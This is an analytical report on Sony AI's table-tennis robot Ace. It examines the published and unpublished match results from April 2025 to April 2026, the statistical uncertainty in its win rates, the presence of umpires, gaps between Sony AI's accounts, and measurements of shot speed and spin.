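Independent specialists peer-reviewed the manuscript before *Nature* accepted it. They assessed its report of the seven April 2025 matches, its account of how the robot works, and its measurements of the robot's shots. They did not assess the two later series. The press release, project website and feature article were also outside the journal's review, even where they describe the April matches.

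The umpires, who watched every point of the April matches, were the main outside check on the scores. Peer reviewers normally judge whether a study's methods suit its question and whether its conclusions follow from its data, but they don't usually attend the experiments or repeat them. Repeating these would be especially hard because the robot is custom-built and the full-size version is on Sony's own court.

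Five matches give only a rough idea of how often Ace would beat trained players, and peer review cannot change that. *Nature* could still reasonably decide that a robot able to beat such players was an important advance. Publication is good evidence that the advance was real, but much weaker evidence of Ace's win rate, and no evidence of how the improved robot of 2026 would perform.

The press office wrote the journal's press summary for journalists, according to a note in Nature Asia's Japanese edition. The note refers readers who need more accurate and detailed information to the original paper, which is open access.

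Ace has also played elite players in matches that are missing from the published results. According to Sony AI's website, Sasaki, who first faced the robot in April 2025, "has since come back for multiple matches", and Akagawa took part in "assessments" that month as well as the tournament. Another elite player, Rui Takenaka, has both won and lost against Ace, according to Dunham. Sony AI has not said how many such matches there were or who won them. Results from even a few of them would be a useful addition to the five in the study, especially if they included repeated matches against the same player.

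## The December 2025 matches and the win over Mayuka Taira

Ace first won a match against a professional in December 2025, eight months after losing to Ando and Sone. Sony AI announced the win in April 2026, in the press release that accompanied the *Nature* study. According to the release, Ace played four new opponents in December, two professionals and two elite players, and beat all of them except one professional. Sony AI did not name the four players or give any scores in the release.

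Most of the names can be inferred from other accounts. Dunham reported for Reuters that Mayuka Taira lost a match to Ace in December 2025. Sony AI's project website connects only one other professional, Kazuhiro Yoshimura, with that month, so he must have been the professional who beat Ace. By the same reasoning, the two beaten elite players were Honoka Nozaki and Haruki Maehara, the only elite players on the website who first played Ace that month.

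At least three more people seem to have played Ace in December. According to the website, Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka were at the same event, and AIhub published a photograph of the coach Yamato Kawamata in a match against the robot that month.

| Opponent in December 2025 | Level | Result | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayuka Taira | Professional | Ace won | Reported by Dunham |
| Kazuhiro Yoshimura | Professional | Ace lost | By elimination |
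| Honoka Nozaki | Elite | Ace won | By elimination |
| Haruki Maehara | Elite | Ace won | By elimination |
| Akito Saeki | Elite | Not published | – |
| Rui Takenaka | Elite | Not published | – |
| Yamato Kawamata | Coach | Not published | – |

### Mayuka Taira

Sony AI's feature article describes Taira as a Japanese professional known for reaching the women's singles final at the 2019 US Open. She had lost in the early rounds in 2018.

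Marshall (2019), who covered the event for the ITTF, gives the scores of Taira's last three singles matches. Taira beat Wang Chen of the United States four games to one in the quarter-final and the defending champion, Liu Juan, four games to two in the semi-final. Four of the six games against Liu had a two-point margin. Taira lost the final to the American Lily Zhang four games to one. She won the first game 11–8 and lost the third 10–12, but took only five points in each of the last two. She also won the mixed doubles with Tomoya Fujimura.

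Zhang was a strong opponent who had won the Pan American title that September and reached the World Cup semi-finals in October. Taira's run is therefore good evidence that she could compete with international players in 2019, but it is a poor guide to her form in December 2025.

Sony AI has published less about Taira's level than about the levels of Ace's later opponents. The project website describes her only as "Professional Level", whereas Sony AI's June 2026 blog post gives the best world ranking and league history of each professional who played Ace in 2026. It is therefore hard to tell whether Taira, the first professional Ace beat, was closer in strength to Hirano, once ranked 5th in the world, or to Nagao, whose best ranking was 195th.

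### Kazuhiro Yoshimura

Yoshimura was born in 1996, plays right-handed and is the younger brother of Maharu Yoshimura, also a table tennis player. He won his biggest singles title at the Hong Kong Open in May 2018. Marshall (2018) called him a "somewhat surprise champion" because he had to qualify for the main draw. In the final, he beat another qualifier, Cho Seungmin of South Korea, by four games to one. His best previous result was second place at a lower-level event in Spain in 2017.

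Kazuhiro Yoshimura reached his best world ranking, 35th, in September 2019, according to his tabletennis.media profile. He has won at least two Japanese league titles with his clubs. He was still competing internationally when he played Ace. The profile lists singles honours at WTT Feeder events, the lower tier of the professional tour, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In early November 2026 he was ranked 130th in the world.

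Yoshimura had ranked much higher than any of the four men who played Ace in 2026, whose best rankings were between 99th and 296th. His win over the robot is not surprising, and it is the best available evidence of how Ace did against a man who had been near the top of the sport. A score would make it better evidence, because it would help show how close Ace already was to the level of a very good male professional.

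### No published scores

Neither Sony AI's written accounts nor Dunham nor Leistner gives game scores for the December matches. Leistner reports only that Ace beat three of four highly skilled players. Sony AI's short film covers the period up to December 2025 and may show parts of matches, but selected footage would not provide the full results.

No scores are available for the December matches and, unlike for April 2025, there are no game totals from which to work them out. Sony AI has not said whether the matches were best of three games or best of five, and it used both formats against professionals in its other series. Ace could therefore have beaten Taira 2–0, 2–1, 3–0, 3–1 or 3–2.

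A win in straight games, with scores like 11–4, would mean Ace was clearly the better player that day, while a last game that ended 11–10 would mean Taira was one point from winning the match.

It is also unclear how many matches Ace played against each opponent in December. It played one against each in April 2025 but several in 2026, and the number affects what "defeated" means. In its April 2026 press release, Sony AI wrote that Ace had defeated all three of its March opponents "at least once". The full results, published in June, show that Ace lost two of its three matches against one of them, Ryuzaki. The release doesn't use "at least once" for the December matches, which suggests that Ace played each opponent only once, but this doesn't rule out that Taira also won a match.

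Sony AI's feature article opens with the longest description of Ace playing Taira. Taira hits a smash that would normally win the point, the ball dips towards the corner, and Ace returns it. Peter Dürr, the project's leader, clenches his fists and shouts "Yes!" The article does not mention the score or who won the rally. It dates the scene to "a recent afternoon", although the match took place four months before publication. Either the phrase is loose or Taira played the robot again later.

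There is better evidence that officials were present. Another of AIhub's photographs shows them beside Taira, and its caption calls the match "official". The feature article also groups a picture of Taira preparing to receive Ace's serve with one of an official referee watching a match in Tokyo, but the caption of the referee picture gives no date. Sony AI states that licensed umpires judged matches in the other two series, but it has published no such statement about December. Outside officials probably judged the match against Taira, but it is less certain that they judged those against the elite players.

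### Four opponents or seven

The press release reports two elite players in December, and the project website reports four. The simplest explanation is the word "new" in the release, which may mean that Sony AI counted only first-time opponents. That would leave out Saeki, Takenaka and Kawamata, who had all played Ace before.

If so, the press release's count of three wins against four opponents is accurate but is not Ace's full record for the month. If each of the other three people played one match, Ace would have won between three and six of its seven matches, or 43 to 86 per cent. Takenaka told Reuters, in comments that Sony AI supplied, how a simple serve had helped in a win over Ace. The comments do not include a date, so that win may not have come in December.

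Reporting new opponents separately may make sense, because results against players who have practised with Ace are harder to interpret. Those players know how it plays, and the team has data on them. Matches with Kawamata, a coach who had worked with the project for two years, may have been closer to demonstrations than to tests. But Saeki had also been one of the five elite opponents in the *Nature* study. A second match against him, eight months later, would have been the most direct comparison between Ace in April and Ace in December, and its result is missing.

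News reports repeated the figure of four opponents without the word "new". O'Brien and Leistner both wrote that Ace had beaten all but one of four skilled players in December, and both articles include a photograph of Saeki playing Ace that month, so readers would naturally assume he was one of the four. Leistner also quotes "another professional player", Kinjiro Nakamura, who competed at the 1992 Olympics. Nakamura was commenting on a shot he had seen Ace play, and Sony AI does not list him among its opponents.

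### The first game, match or demonstration

Sony AI said in June 2026 that Ace won its "first game" against a professional in December 2025. It presumably meant "match", because Ace had already won a game against a professional in April 2025. The same post's later mention of the "first recorded win over a professional" fits that reading, as do Dunham's report and the caption about an official match.

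The post also doesn't make clear which matches Sony AI considers the first of their kind. After listing the results of February to April 2026, Sony AI says Ace's performance is, to its knowledge, the first demonstration of a robot beating professional-level opponents in an adversarial sport under official rules. If Ace beat Taira under official rules in December, that match was the first demonstration, and the 2026 wins confirmed it. Sony AI may have meant all of Ace's wins since December, or it may have considered the 2026 matches a better demonstration because it could publish their scores.

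World rankings may be another reason. Sony AI says in the post that its goal was to beat a "professionally ranked" player by the time the study appeared in April 2026. It says it succeeded but doesn't specify the match. If Taira held a ranking in December 2025, the win over her would have met the goal; otherwise, the first win over a ranked professional came in 2026.

The win over Taira has also been easy to miss. JST's English article on the *Nature* study, dated 24 June 2026, reports that professional players defeated Ace and does not mention the December matches, although Sony AI had announced the win two months earlier.

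### How much the results can show

Ace's win over Taira is not in serious doubt. Taira commented in Sony AI's publicity on playing Ace, and she posed with the robot and the officials after the match. The win shows that a robot can beat a professional in a match, which Ace had twice failed to do in April.

The December win over Taira is much weaker evidence that Ace had improved. Ace lost both its matches against professionals in April and won one of two in December. If it had not improved, the professionals were equally strong, and it was going to win exactly one of the four matches, there was still a 50 per cent chance that the win would come in December. The results against elite players are no more conclusive. Ace won three of five matches in April and beat both new opponents in December, but a robot with a steady 60 per cent chance of winning each match would win two in a row 36 per cent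 of the time.

Ace won one of its two matches against professionals, which gives a 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval of 9 to 91 per cent for its underlying win rate against them. It won three of four matches against all the new opponents, for an interval of 30 to 95 per cent. Both calculations assume one match per opponent.

The case for improvement therefore rests on how Ace played. Sony AI reports faster shots and rallies in the matches after April, and Peter Stone, its chief scientist, said that by December the robot was hitting the ball as hard and with as much spin as people do. Because each match contains many shots, measurements of them could show improvement even without match scores. But Sony AI's press release describes the shots of December and March together, so it is unclear how much of the change had happened by the time Ace played Taira.

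A rematch with either professional would also have helped, but neither Taira nor Yoshimura played in the 2026 series. In the published record, Taira has not had a chance to reverse her defeat, and Yoshimura remains unbeaten against Ace.

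## The matches of February to April 2026

In its third series, Ace played 24 matches against eight professionals over nine weeks and won 17. Sony AI published the score of every game, which it had not done for either series in 2025. Each match was best of three games. Sony AI lists each opponent's games in order, and the matches below are inferred from that order and the best-of-three format. The inferred results agree with every win rate Sony AI gives. Ace's score comes first, and semicolons separate the matches.

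| Date (2026) | Opponent | Sex | Best world ranking | Outside umpires | Game scores | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Takako Nagao | F | 195 | No | 11–4, 11–7; 11–9, 11–8; 11–5, 11–8 | 3–0 |
| 26 February (first two matches) | Maki Shiomi | F | 32 | No | 11–6, 11–4; 11–9, 10–11, 7–11 | 1–1 |
| 26 February (last two matches) | Maki Shiomi | F | 32 | No | 11–7, 11–8; 11–5, 9–11, 11–0 | 2–0 |
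| 4 March | Daito Ono | M | 296 | No | 9–11, 7–11; 7–11, 5–11; 6–11, 5–11 | 0–3 |
| 18 March | Maki Shiomi | F | 32 | No | 11–10, 11–7; 11–3, 11–3 | 2–0 |
| 18 March | Shunsuke Okano | M | 179 | No | 11–5, 11–5; 11–0, 11–3 | 2–0 |
| 25 March | Miyuu Kihara | F | 13 | Yes | 11–1, 11–3; 11–6, 11–2; 11–6, 6–11, 11–5 | 3–0 |
| 25 March | Tonin Ryuzaki | M | 99 | Yes | 11–3, 11–2; 9–11, 7–11; 11–5, 7–11, 9–11 | 1–2 |
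| 25 March | Fumiya Igarashi | M | 211 | Yes | 11–8, 5–11, 10–11; 11–10, 11–5 | 1–1 |
| 21 April | Miu Hirano | F | 5 | Yes | 11–6, 11–3; 11–3, 11–7 | 2–0 |

Sony AI correctly states that Ace won at least one match against all but one opponent, but this is a low standard because Ace played each opponent two to four times. Four of the eight professionals also won at least one match against Ace: Shiomi, Ono, Ryuzaki and Igarashi. Ace won most of its matches against five players, won half against Igarashi, and lost most or all against Ryuzaki and Ono.

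If each player's first games against Ace were counted as one best-of-five match, the usual length in Japan's T.League, Ace would have beaten seven of the eight players, all except Ono. It would have beaten Ryuzaki and Igarashi by three games to two and the other five without losing a game. The players might have played differently in a longer match, but this count suggests that Ace's total of seven does not depend on having several attempts at each opponent.

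### The eight opponents

Hirano and Kihara were the two best-known opponents and the only ones who had ranked in the world's top 30. Hirano reached fifth in the world in July 2017. She won silver with the Japanese women's team at the Tokyo and Paris Olympics and placed fifth in singles in Paris. Kihara reached 13th in the world in August 2022. In April 2026 Kihara ranked 26th and Hirano 31st, so Sony AI calls Kihara, rather than Hirano, the highest-ranked player Ace has beaten.

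The other two women were further from their best years. Shiomi ranked 32nd in March 2018 and led the under-21 ranking in December 2020. Nagao's best ranking was 195th, in April 2017. Both left the T.League in 2025 for another domestic competition, the Japan Table Tennis League, and neither had a world ranking in April 2026.

Among the men, Ryuzaki had the highest peak ranking, 99th in September 2017, but he also had no current ranking. Okano and Igarashi were close to their best, ranking 179th and 211th in January 2026 and 193rd and 223rd in April. Ono had the lowest peak of all eight players, 296th in September 2025, and had fallen to 357th by April. Okano and Ono play for the same T.League club, TT Saitama.

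Sony AI's profiles contain at least one likely error. They give both Hirano and Igarashi a best under-21 ranking of 35th, in March 2018. Hirano had ranked fifth among all women eight months earlier, so the entry probably belongs only to Igarashi.

The profiles also show that Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki, three of the "seven ranked professionals" Sony AI says Ace beat, had no ranking in April 2026. Four of the players Ace beat had a current ranking: Hirano, Kihara, Okano and Igarashi. Sony AI describes its opponents as having a "current or recent" ranking, and its claim holds only in that looser sense.

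World ranking was a poor predictor of results against Ace. Ono won all six of his games and outscored the robot 66–39. Okano, who ranked well above him, lost all four of his, one of them 11–0, and was outscored 44–13. Among the women, the two with the best careers did worst. Hirano won 30 per cent of the points she played and Kihara 32 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for Nagao and 39 per cent for Shiomi over her two visits.

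There are two plausible reasons. A ranking reflects results against people, and a style that troubles people may not trouble a robot that measures spin directly. The robot also kept changing. Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026) report in *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* that it had 17 different serves available in February, 21 in March and 22 in April, and that the team replaced serves that had tended to lose points. Nagao and Ono therefore faced a somewhat different machine from the one Hirano played. Ace won 6 of its 10 matches up to 4 March and 11 of 14 from 18 March onwards. The higher win rate could reflect a better robot or different opponents, since only Shiomi played in both periods.

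### Results against women and men

Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women and 4 of its 10 against men. The table below gives the totals with a 95 per cent Wilson interval for each match win rate.

| Matches | Won by Ace | Wilson interval | Games | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 of 24 (71%) | 51–85% | 37–16 | 525–367 |
| Against women | 13 of 14 (93%) | 69–99% | 27–4 | 329–189 |
| Against men | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17–69% | 10–12 | 196–178 |
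| With outside umpires | 7 of 10 (70%) | 40–89% | 16–7 | 229–152 |
| Without outside umpires | 10 of 14 (71%) | 45–88% | 21–9 | 296–215 |

The gap between women and men is the clearest pattern in the results. If Ace's seven defeats had fallen at random among the 24 matches, the chance that the women were responsible for at most one of them would be less than 1 per cent. This calculation treats the matches as independent, but three of the seven defeats were against Ono.

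Counting players instead of matches is more cautious. Ace won most of its matches against five of the eight players (all four women and Okano). A random five of the eight would include all four women about 7 per cent of the time. With so few opponents, the scores alone cannot rule out that Ace happened to meet two or three men whose playing styles worked well against it.

There are independent reasons to expect a real difference. The best men generally hit the ball harder and with more spin than the best women, and Hirano guessed after her matches that Ace would rank far higher among women than among men. The men in this series were also ranked far below the top, whereas the women included two current top-35 players. An equally accomplished group of men would probably have done better than six wins in ten.

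The men's matches were less one-sided in points than in results. Ace outscored the four men 196–178 overall, but only because it beat Okano heavily. The other three men together outscored it 165–152.

On these totals, Sony AI's claim that Ace is "capable of consistently outperforming professional players" is fair for the women it played. Ace won most of its matches against each of them, and only Shiomi won a match. The claim is wrong for the men, because Ace lost more matches than it won against them and one of them did not lose a game to it.

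### How uncertain the win rate is

The interval for Ace's win rate across all 24 matches, 51 to 85 per cent, suggests that Ace was more likely than not to beat these professionals, but it is too narrow, because matches against the same player on the same day are not independent. If Ace had a steady 71 per cent chance of winning each match, it would lose three in a row to a given opponent only 2.5 per cent of the time. Yet Ono won all three of his matches, and none of his six games was closer than 11–9.

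Ace won 59 per cent of points. If it had had that chance of winning each point against every opponent, it would have won about 80 per cent of games and almost 90 per cent of best-of-three matches. It won only 70 per cent of games and 71 per cent of matches. Many of its points came in games it won by a much wider margin than it needed, such as the 11–0 and 11–3 against Okano, and it had no such surplus against Ono.

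A simple correction is to calculate Ace's win rate against each of the eight players and treat those eight rates as the data. Their average is also 71 per cent, but they range from 0 to 100. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that average runs from about 39 to 100 per cent. This method is rough with so few players, but it better reflects the uncertainty about how Ace would do against a new professional of this kind. By this method, the results do not establish that Ace would win more than half its matches.

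Even this wider interval is valid only if the eight players resemble the professionals one wants to draw conclusions about. They were volunteers, four women and four men, with peak rankings spread over almost 300 places. Ace's 71 per cent win rate is an average over this group. With the same win rates against each sex, its overall rate would have been about 80 per cent against six women and two men, and about 53 per cent against two women and six men.

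The number of matches per player also varied, from two to four on a single day, and Sony AI has not said how it decided this. If the players or the team decided as they went along, the choice could have affected the totals. Counting only the first match against each opponent avoids this problem and is closest to the April 2025 format of one match per player. Ace won six of these eight matches, which gives an interval of 41 to 93 per cent for its win rate.

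The first matches also allow a fairer comparison with 2025. Ace lost to both professionals in April 2025 and, as far as the published results show, beat one of two in December. Its record improved from one win in four matches to six in eight, which suggests progress but could be due to chance. If the seven wins had fallen at random among the twelve matches, the first four would have included at most one win 15 per cent of the time.

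The games are stronger evidence of improvement. Ace won one of seven games against professionals in April 2025 and 37 of 53 in 2026. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, although games in the same match are not independent and the opponents were different. Sony AI calls the change "a significant leap", and the 2026 scores support a large improvement over April 2025. They cannot show how much of it had happened by December, because that month's scores are missing.

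### The matches without outside umpires

Sony AI writes in its June 2026 post that four licensed umpires officiated all the matches. This conflicts with a note under the post's results, which marks five of the nine meetings (14 of the 24 matches) as internal assessments. The note is presumably correct, since it is more specific.

Ace won ten of the 14 matches without umpires (71 per cent) and seven of the ten with umpires (70 per cent), so there is no sign that it did better without them. It also won almost the same share of games in both sets of matches. The opponents were roughly comparable, since each set involved two women and two men. Ace won two of five matches against men in each set, and against women it won all five matches with umpires and eight of nine without.

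This is reassuring mainly about large effects, because the two intervals, 40 to 89 per cent and 45 to 88 per cent, are too wide to reveal a moderate advantage in either direction. But Ace's most damaging result of the series, its three losses to Ono, came from an internal assessment, and Sony AI could easily have left it out in June if it had wanted to hide awkward results.

In its press release of 22 April, Sony AI reported March matches and wins against only three professionals: Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi, who had played under outside umpires on 25 March. The release does not mention Ono, who had won all his matches on 4 March, or Okano, who had lost his on 18 March. It also leaves out the February matches. Hirano does not appear either, possibly because she played only the day before the announcement.

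Sony AI could sensibly have limited its announcement to umpired matches, but it did not say that it was doing so. A reader of the release would have concluded that Ace had beaten every new professional it met in March. Gizmodo made a different, minor error, reporting that Ace "won three matches against professionals" that month. Ace beat three players on 25 March, but it won five of the eight matches it played against them.

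Shiomi's meeting with Ace on 26 February may not have been an internal assessment. Torrente and colleagues list Shiomi's February matches among the sessions they studied, and write that the robot played in tournaments "officiated by licensed umpires". They apply the same description to the tournament of December 2025, for which Sony AI had not otherwise mentioned licensed umpires. If Shiomi's meeting did have outside umpires, Ace's record would be ten wins in 14 matches with them and seven in ten without, the reverse of the present figures. Under either count, Ace won about 70% of its matches both with and without outside umpires.

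The serve paper's phrase may be too general. Sony AI marked each internal assessment individually in its table, and nobody would gain from labelling an umpired match as unumpired.

### Whether opponents adapted to Ace

Ryuzaki's three matches are the best evidence that a professional can learn to beat Ace within a day. He lost the first match 3–11, 2–11, one of the heaviest defeats of the series. He won the second 11–9, 11–7 and the third 5–11, 11–7, 11–9.

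He won 19 per cent of the points in the first match, 58 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. If his chance of winning a point had stayed the same all day, a gap this large between the first match and the other two would occur by chance well under 1 per cent of the time. His change was the most striking among eight opponents, and singling it out makes it look rarer than it is, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

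Ryuzaki won two of the three matches even though Ace outscored him 65–54 over the day. Igarashi drew 1–1 despite scoring three fewer points than the robot. If Ryuzaki's seven games had been a single best-of-seven match, the length of Olympic singles, he would have lost the first two games and won 4–3. In a best-of-five match he would have lost 3–2, so the result would have depended on how long he had to learn how the robot played.

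The other players' results are more mixed. The next table gives each opponent's share of the points in successive matches on the same day.

| Opponent | First match | Second match | Third match | Fourth match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 33% | 44% | 37% | – |
| Shiomi, 26 February | 31% | 53% | 41% | 34% |
| Ono | 58% | 65% | 67% | – |
| Shiomi, 18 March | 44% | 21% | – | – |
| Okano | 31% | 12% | – | – |
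| Kihara | 15% | 27% | 44% | – |
| Ryuzaki | 19% | 58% | 50% | – |
| Igarashi | 54% | 41% | – | – |
| Hirano | 29% | 31% | – | – |

Six of the eight players won a larger share of the points in their second match than in their first, counting only the matches from Shiomi's first visit for him. If improvement and decline were equally likely, six or more of eight players would improve about 14 per cent of the time. The eight players' combined share rose from 37 to 44 per cent, mostly because of Ryuzaki. Without him, the share rose from 39 to 41 per cent.

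Kihara's results show a weaker version of the same pattern. She scored four points in her first match, eight in her second and 22 in her third, in which she won a game 11–6, but she lost all three matches. Ono's share of the points also rose slightly, though he was already winning. Okano did much worse in his second match than in his first, and Igarashi won his first match and lost his second.

For the five players who had at least three matches, their combined share of points was 33 per cent in the first, 50 per cent in the second and 47 per cent in the third. They improved substantially after the first match but not after the second. These five may not be typical, because players who felt they were improving may have been keener to play a third match. Sony AI has not explained why Okano, Igarashi and Hirano had only two.

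The five players could have improved without working out the robot's tactics, simply by warming up or getting used to the court and the timing of the robot's one-armed serve. Either would produce a quick gain that soon levels off, which is roughly the pattern in their figures.

Ace's developers have tried to make such learning harder by limiting how often an opponent sees the same serve. According to Torrente and colleagues, the robot groups its serves by the kind and amount of spin, and after each serve it chooses the least-used one from a different group. Ace had 21 serves available in March, so Ryuzaki would have received each about three times over his 119 points.

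A weakness in the rallies may be easier to find and exploit. Boing Boing reports that an elite player who had beaten Ace found that it struggled with balls without spin. An opponent who discovers such a weakness can keep using it, at least until the team retrains the robot. Mukai and colleagues, who designed Ace's hardware, also concede that high-ranking players' ability to adapt may hinder further progress.

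Shiomi's return visit provides little evidence about whether such learning lasts. Her share of the points fell from 41 per cent on 26 February to 34 per cent on 18 March, but the team may have altered the robot in between. A player who returned several times to face an unchanged Ace would provide much better evidence.

### Players and matches missing from the results

Sony AI stated that all the 2026 opponents were new to Ace, but Shiomi was meeting it for the second time. Leaving that meeting out would lower Ace's record only slightly, from 17 wins in 24 (71 per cent) to 15 in 22 (68 per cent).

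A more serious discrepancy concerns the number of opponents. Mukai and colleagues write that Ace played nine professionals in the spring of 2026 and beat eight of them, citing Sony AI's results. Those results, published in the same month, list eight players, of whom Ace beat seven.

One of two possible explanations for the figure of eight out of nine is that it counts columns in the results. There are nine columns because Shiomi appears twice, and Ace won at least one match in eight of them.

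The other possibility is that a player is missing from the results. Mukai and colleagues thank 13 professionals who played with Ace. Four played in the 2025 series and eight appear in the 2026 results, which leaves Seiya Kishikawa. If he played in the spring of 2026, he was the ninth opponent, and Ace must have beaten him at least once, because Ono was the only opponent it did not beat. He would also be the fifth man in the series, and Ace's record there is weakest against men.

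The acknowledgement alone does not settle this, because it does not show when each person played or whether they played a match at all. It also misspells at least one name, giving Kakeru Sone as "Takeru". Torrente and colleagues do not list Kishikawa either.

The serve paper by Torrente and colleagues points to further unpublished matches. For February 2026, it lists two unnamed elite men alongside Shiomi. Sony AI's June post covers only professionals, and the two men's results do not appear anywhere else. The paper also lists a November 2025 session with five elite players, which Sony AI's other accounts do not mention. It omits Nagao, Ono and Okano, as well as Shiomi's return visit.

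Torrente and colleagues' counts of serves do not match the published scores. They count 109 serves by Ace against Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi. Those three players' games contained 318 points, and since the players take turns to serve, Ace should have served for about 159 of them. The count therefore seems to leave out about a third of that day's play. Against Hirano, they count 40 serves by Ace, which is more than the 31 or 32 it should have made in 63 points.

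Some of the extra serves against Hirano may have clipped the net and had to be replayed. An additional game would also explain them, since Ace serves about eight times in a game of average length. Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the scores, but they show that Sony AI's researchers have used different sets of matches for different publications.

The project website does not help to reconcile them. In its April press release, Sony AI referred readers to the site for details of the December and March matches, but in October 2026 the site still listed only players from the 2025 series.

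### After April 2026

Hirano's two matches on 21 April 2026 are the latest that Sony AI has reported. *Advancing AI* (2026), a monthly round-up from Sony AI, dates Ace's wins over ranked professionals to between February and April. The "milestone" it reports for June was the publication of those results.

In late November 2026, Sony AI's *News & Blog Archive* contained no newer post about matches. Torrente and colleagues revised their paper in October, and it was accepted on 7 November. Its list of sessions also ends with Hirano.

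Ace may have played matches since April that Sony AI has not announced. The company has often waited months to publish results, and it took almost four months to publish those against Nagao. It has not announced a rematch with Ono, Ryuzaki or Igarashi, the three men who won at least half of their matches against the robot.

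## How points were won and lost: shot measurements and players' accounts

Evidence of how Ace won, which match scores don't show, comes from Sony AI's measurements of individual shots, mostly from April 2025, and from the remarks of people who played against the robot or watched it.

The cameras that guide Ace also record the match. They locate the ball 200 times a second, and the distance it moves between images gives its speed. Separate camera units measure spin. The same equipment measures both players' shots, so comparisons between Ace and its opponents are probably more reliable than any single speed or spin figure.

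### Returning speed and spin

In April 2025, Ace consistently returned more than 75 per cent of shots with spins of up to 450 radians per second, according to Sony AI. At that spin, the surface of a 40-millimetre ball moves at 9 metres per second relative to its centre.

Ace's return rate, the share of incoming balls it got back onto the table, stayed above 75 per cent against light, medium and heavy spin. This is stronger evidence that Ace can cope with spin than an overall average of 75 per cent would be, because an average could include a much lower rate against heavy spin.

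The heaviest spin in the sport is about 1,000 radians per second, according to Sony AI's project website, *Ace Research Project*. That is more than twice the upper limit of the published range, and Sony AI gives no return rate for spin above that limit.

A return rate also counts a weak return the same as a strong one. Dunham quotes Rui Takenaka, an elite player who beat Ace, as saying that Ace returned complex spin when he served with complex spin. When he used a simple "knuckle" serve, which has little or no spin, Ace returned a simpler ball that he could attack with his next shot. He thought this was the key reason he won. Ace's returns of those simple serves would have raised its return rate even though they helped Takenaka win points.

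Physics may explain part of the difference. A receiver can reuse some of the spin on an incoming ball by brushing it in the direction it is already turning. A knuckle serve provides no spin to reuse, so the receiver has to create all of the spin. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said in the company's feature article that the version of Ace in the *Nature* study did not yet hit with as much force or spin as people. It would therefore have had particular trouble returning a spinless ball aggressively.

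Sony AI also says that the hardware allows Ace to "return balls at linear velocities of up to 19.6m/s". JST makes clear that this is the speed of a ball hit by a human player, not of Ace's own shots. The figure is a maximum and may come from a single shot, so it doesn't show how often Ace returned balls that fast.

Very fast shots caused Ace trouble. Kartikeya Walia, an engineering lecturer at Nottingham Trent University, writes in The Conversation that the professionals exploited limits in Ace's reach and speed and its handling of extreme or deceptive shots. Peter Dürr, the project's leader, told Sony AI that Ace's replies to extreme smashes could land on the table in simulation but fly too far in reality. Sony AI has not published the share of points Ace lost this way.

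### Points won directly from the serve

According to Sony AI, Ace scored 16 service winners against the five elite players, who scored eight between them. The number of serves is not public, but games in 2026 averaged about 17 points. If the 13 games against elite players were of similar length, each side served about 110 times. By this rough estimate, Ace won a point directly with about one serve in seven, and its opponents with about one in 14.

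Eight extra points over 13 games is a modest advantage, but Ace won those games only 7–6, so a few service winners could have decided a match. The two-to-one ratio is less convincing evidence of who served better, because if each of the 24 service winners had been equally likely to come from either side, one side would still have hit at least 16 of them about 15 per cent of the time.

Sony AI describes these as "direct points after serving" without specifying whether they include only serves that the receiver missed completely or also serves that the receiver hit into the net or off the table. If they include both, Ace returned about 93 per cent of the elite players' serves.

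Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* instead gives Ace "a 75% serve return rate". This seems to misread the 75 per cent figure, which Sony AI gives as a return rate across a range of spins, not for serves in particular. If Ace had missed a quarter of its opponents' serves, it would have lost about 27 points that way in the 13 games.

Sony AI has not published the number of service winners in the two matches against professionals. Those figures would help show whether stronger players could read Ace's serves and how well Ace handled better serves than the elite players had hit.

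### Rally length and winning shots

Rallies in Ace's matches averaged 5.0 shots, compared with 3.9 in matches between people, according to Techlicious. The difference can be interpreted with a simple model in which every serve is good and each later shot lands on the table with probability *r*, whoever plays it. The average number of good shots in a rally is then 1/(1 − *r*), or one more if the count includes the miss that ends the rally. Techlicious does not say which count the researchers used, so the table gives results for both.

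| Shots counted | Chance that a shot lands, for rallies of 3.9 | Chance that a shot lands, for rallies of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good shots only | 74% | 80% |
| Good shots and the final miss | 66% | 75% |

Both results for Ace's matches fit its return rate of more than 75 per cent. By either method, players missed about a quarter less often per shot in matches with Ace than in matches between people.

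The average combines both players' shots, so it does not show who missed less; a separate error rate for each side would. Ace may have been more consistent than a human player. But its shots may also have been easier to return, since its fastest was slower than the fastest human shot, and some opponents may have played cautiously against an unfamiliar machine.

The speed of winning shots is more informative about style. People hit their winning shots harder than their other shots, and Techlicious reports that this difference was statistically significant. It calls Ace's winning and ordinary shots "statistically identical", which is too strong because a test can miss a real difference if it includes too few shots. SlashGear writes more cautiously that the robot's winning shots weren't much different from its average ones.

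A shot can win a point because it is very good or because the opponent makes a simple mistake. Researchers include both cases if they count the last successful shot of every rally as the winning shot. By this count, a player who keeps the ball in play and waits for errors will win many points with ordinary shots, which is the pattern in Ace's results.

Techlicious concludes that Ace "just keeps the ball coming back" until the human makes a mistake. Nature Asia writes that Ace won points through diverse types of spin rather than simply faster shots. SlashGear reports that people scored mostly with fast topspin, while the robot used several techniques. Both explanations could be right, because varied spin is one way to make an opponent miss. Data on how often opponents missed after Ace changed its spin would help distinguish them.

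Techlicious gets the match record wrong by calling Ace's later wins over professionals "rematches", when the opponents were new. But its account of winning shots agrees with SlashGear's, and its rally lengths are consistent with the return rate.

### Speed and spin in 2026

In June 2026, Sony AI published a chart comparing shots from the April 2025 matches with shots from the 2026 matches against professionals. Ace hit the ball faster and with more spin in 2026 than in 2025. Its shots were now about as fast as the professionals', but it could not match their heaviest spin. Ace's human opponents hit at similar speeds in both series, but the 2026 group produced substantially more spin.

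The chart shows that Ace still could not match the professionals' heaviest spin. This partly contradicts Stone, who said in April 2026 that Ace was now hitting as hard and with as much spin as people, though he was comparing it with elite players and may have been right about them.

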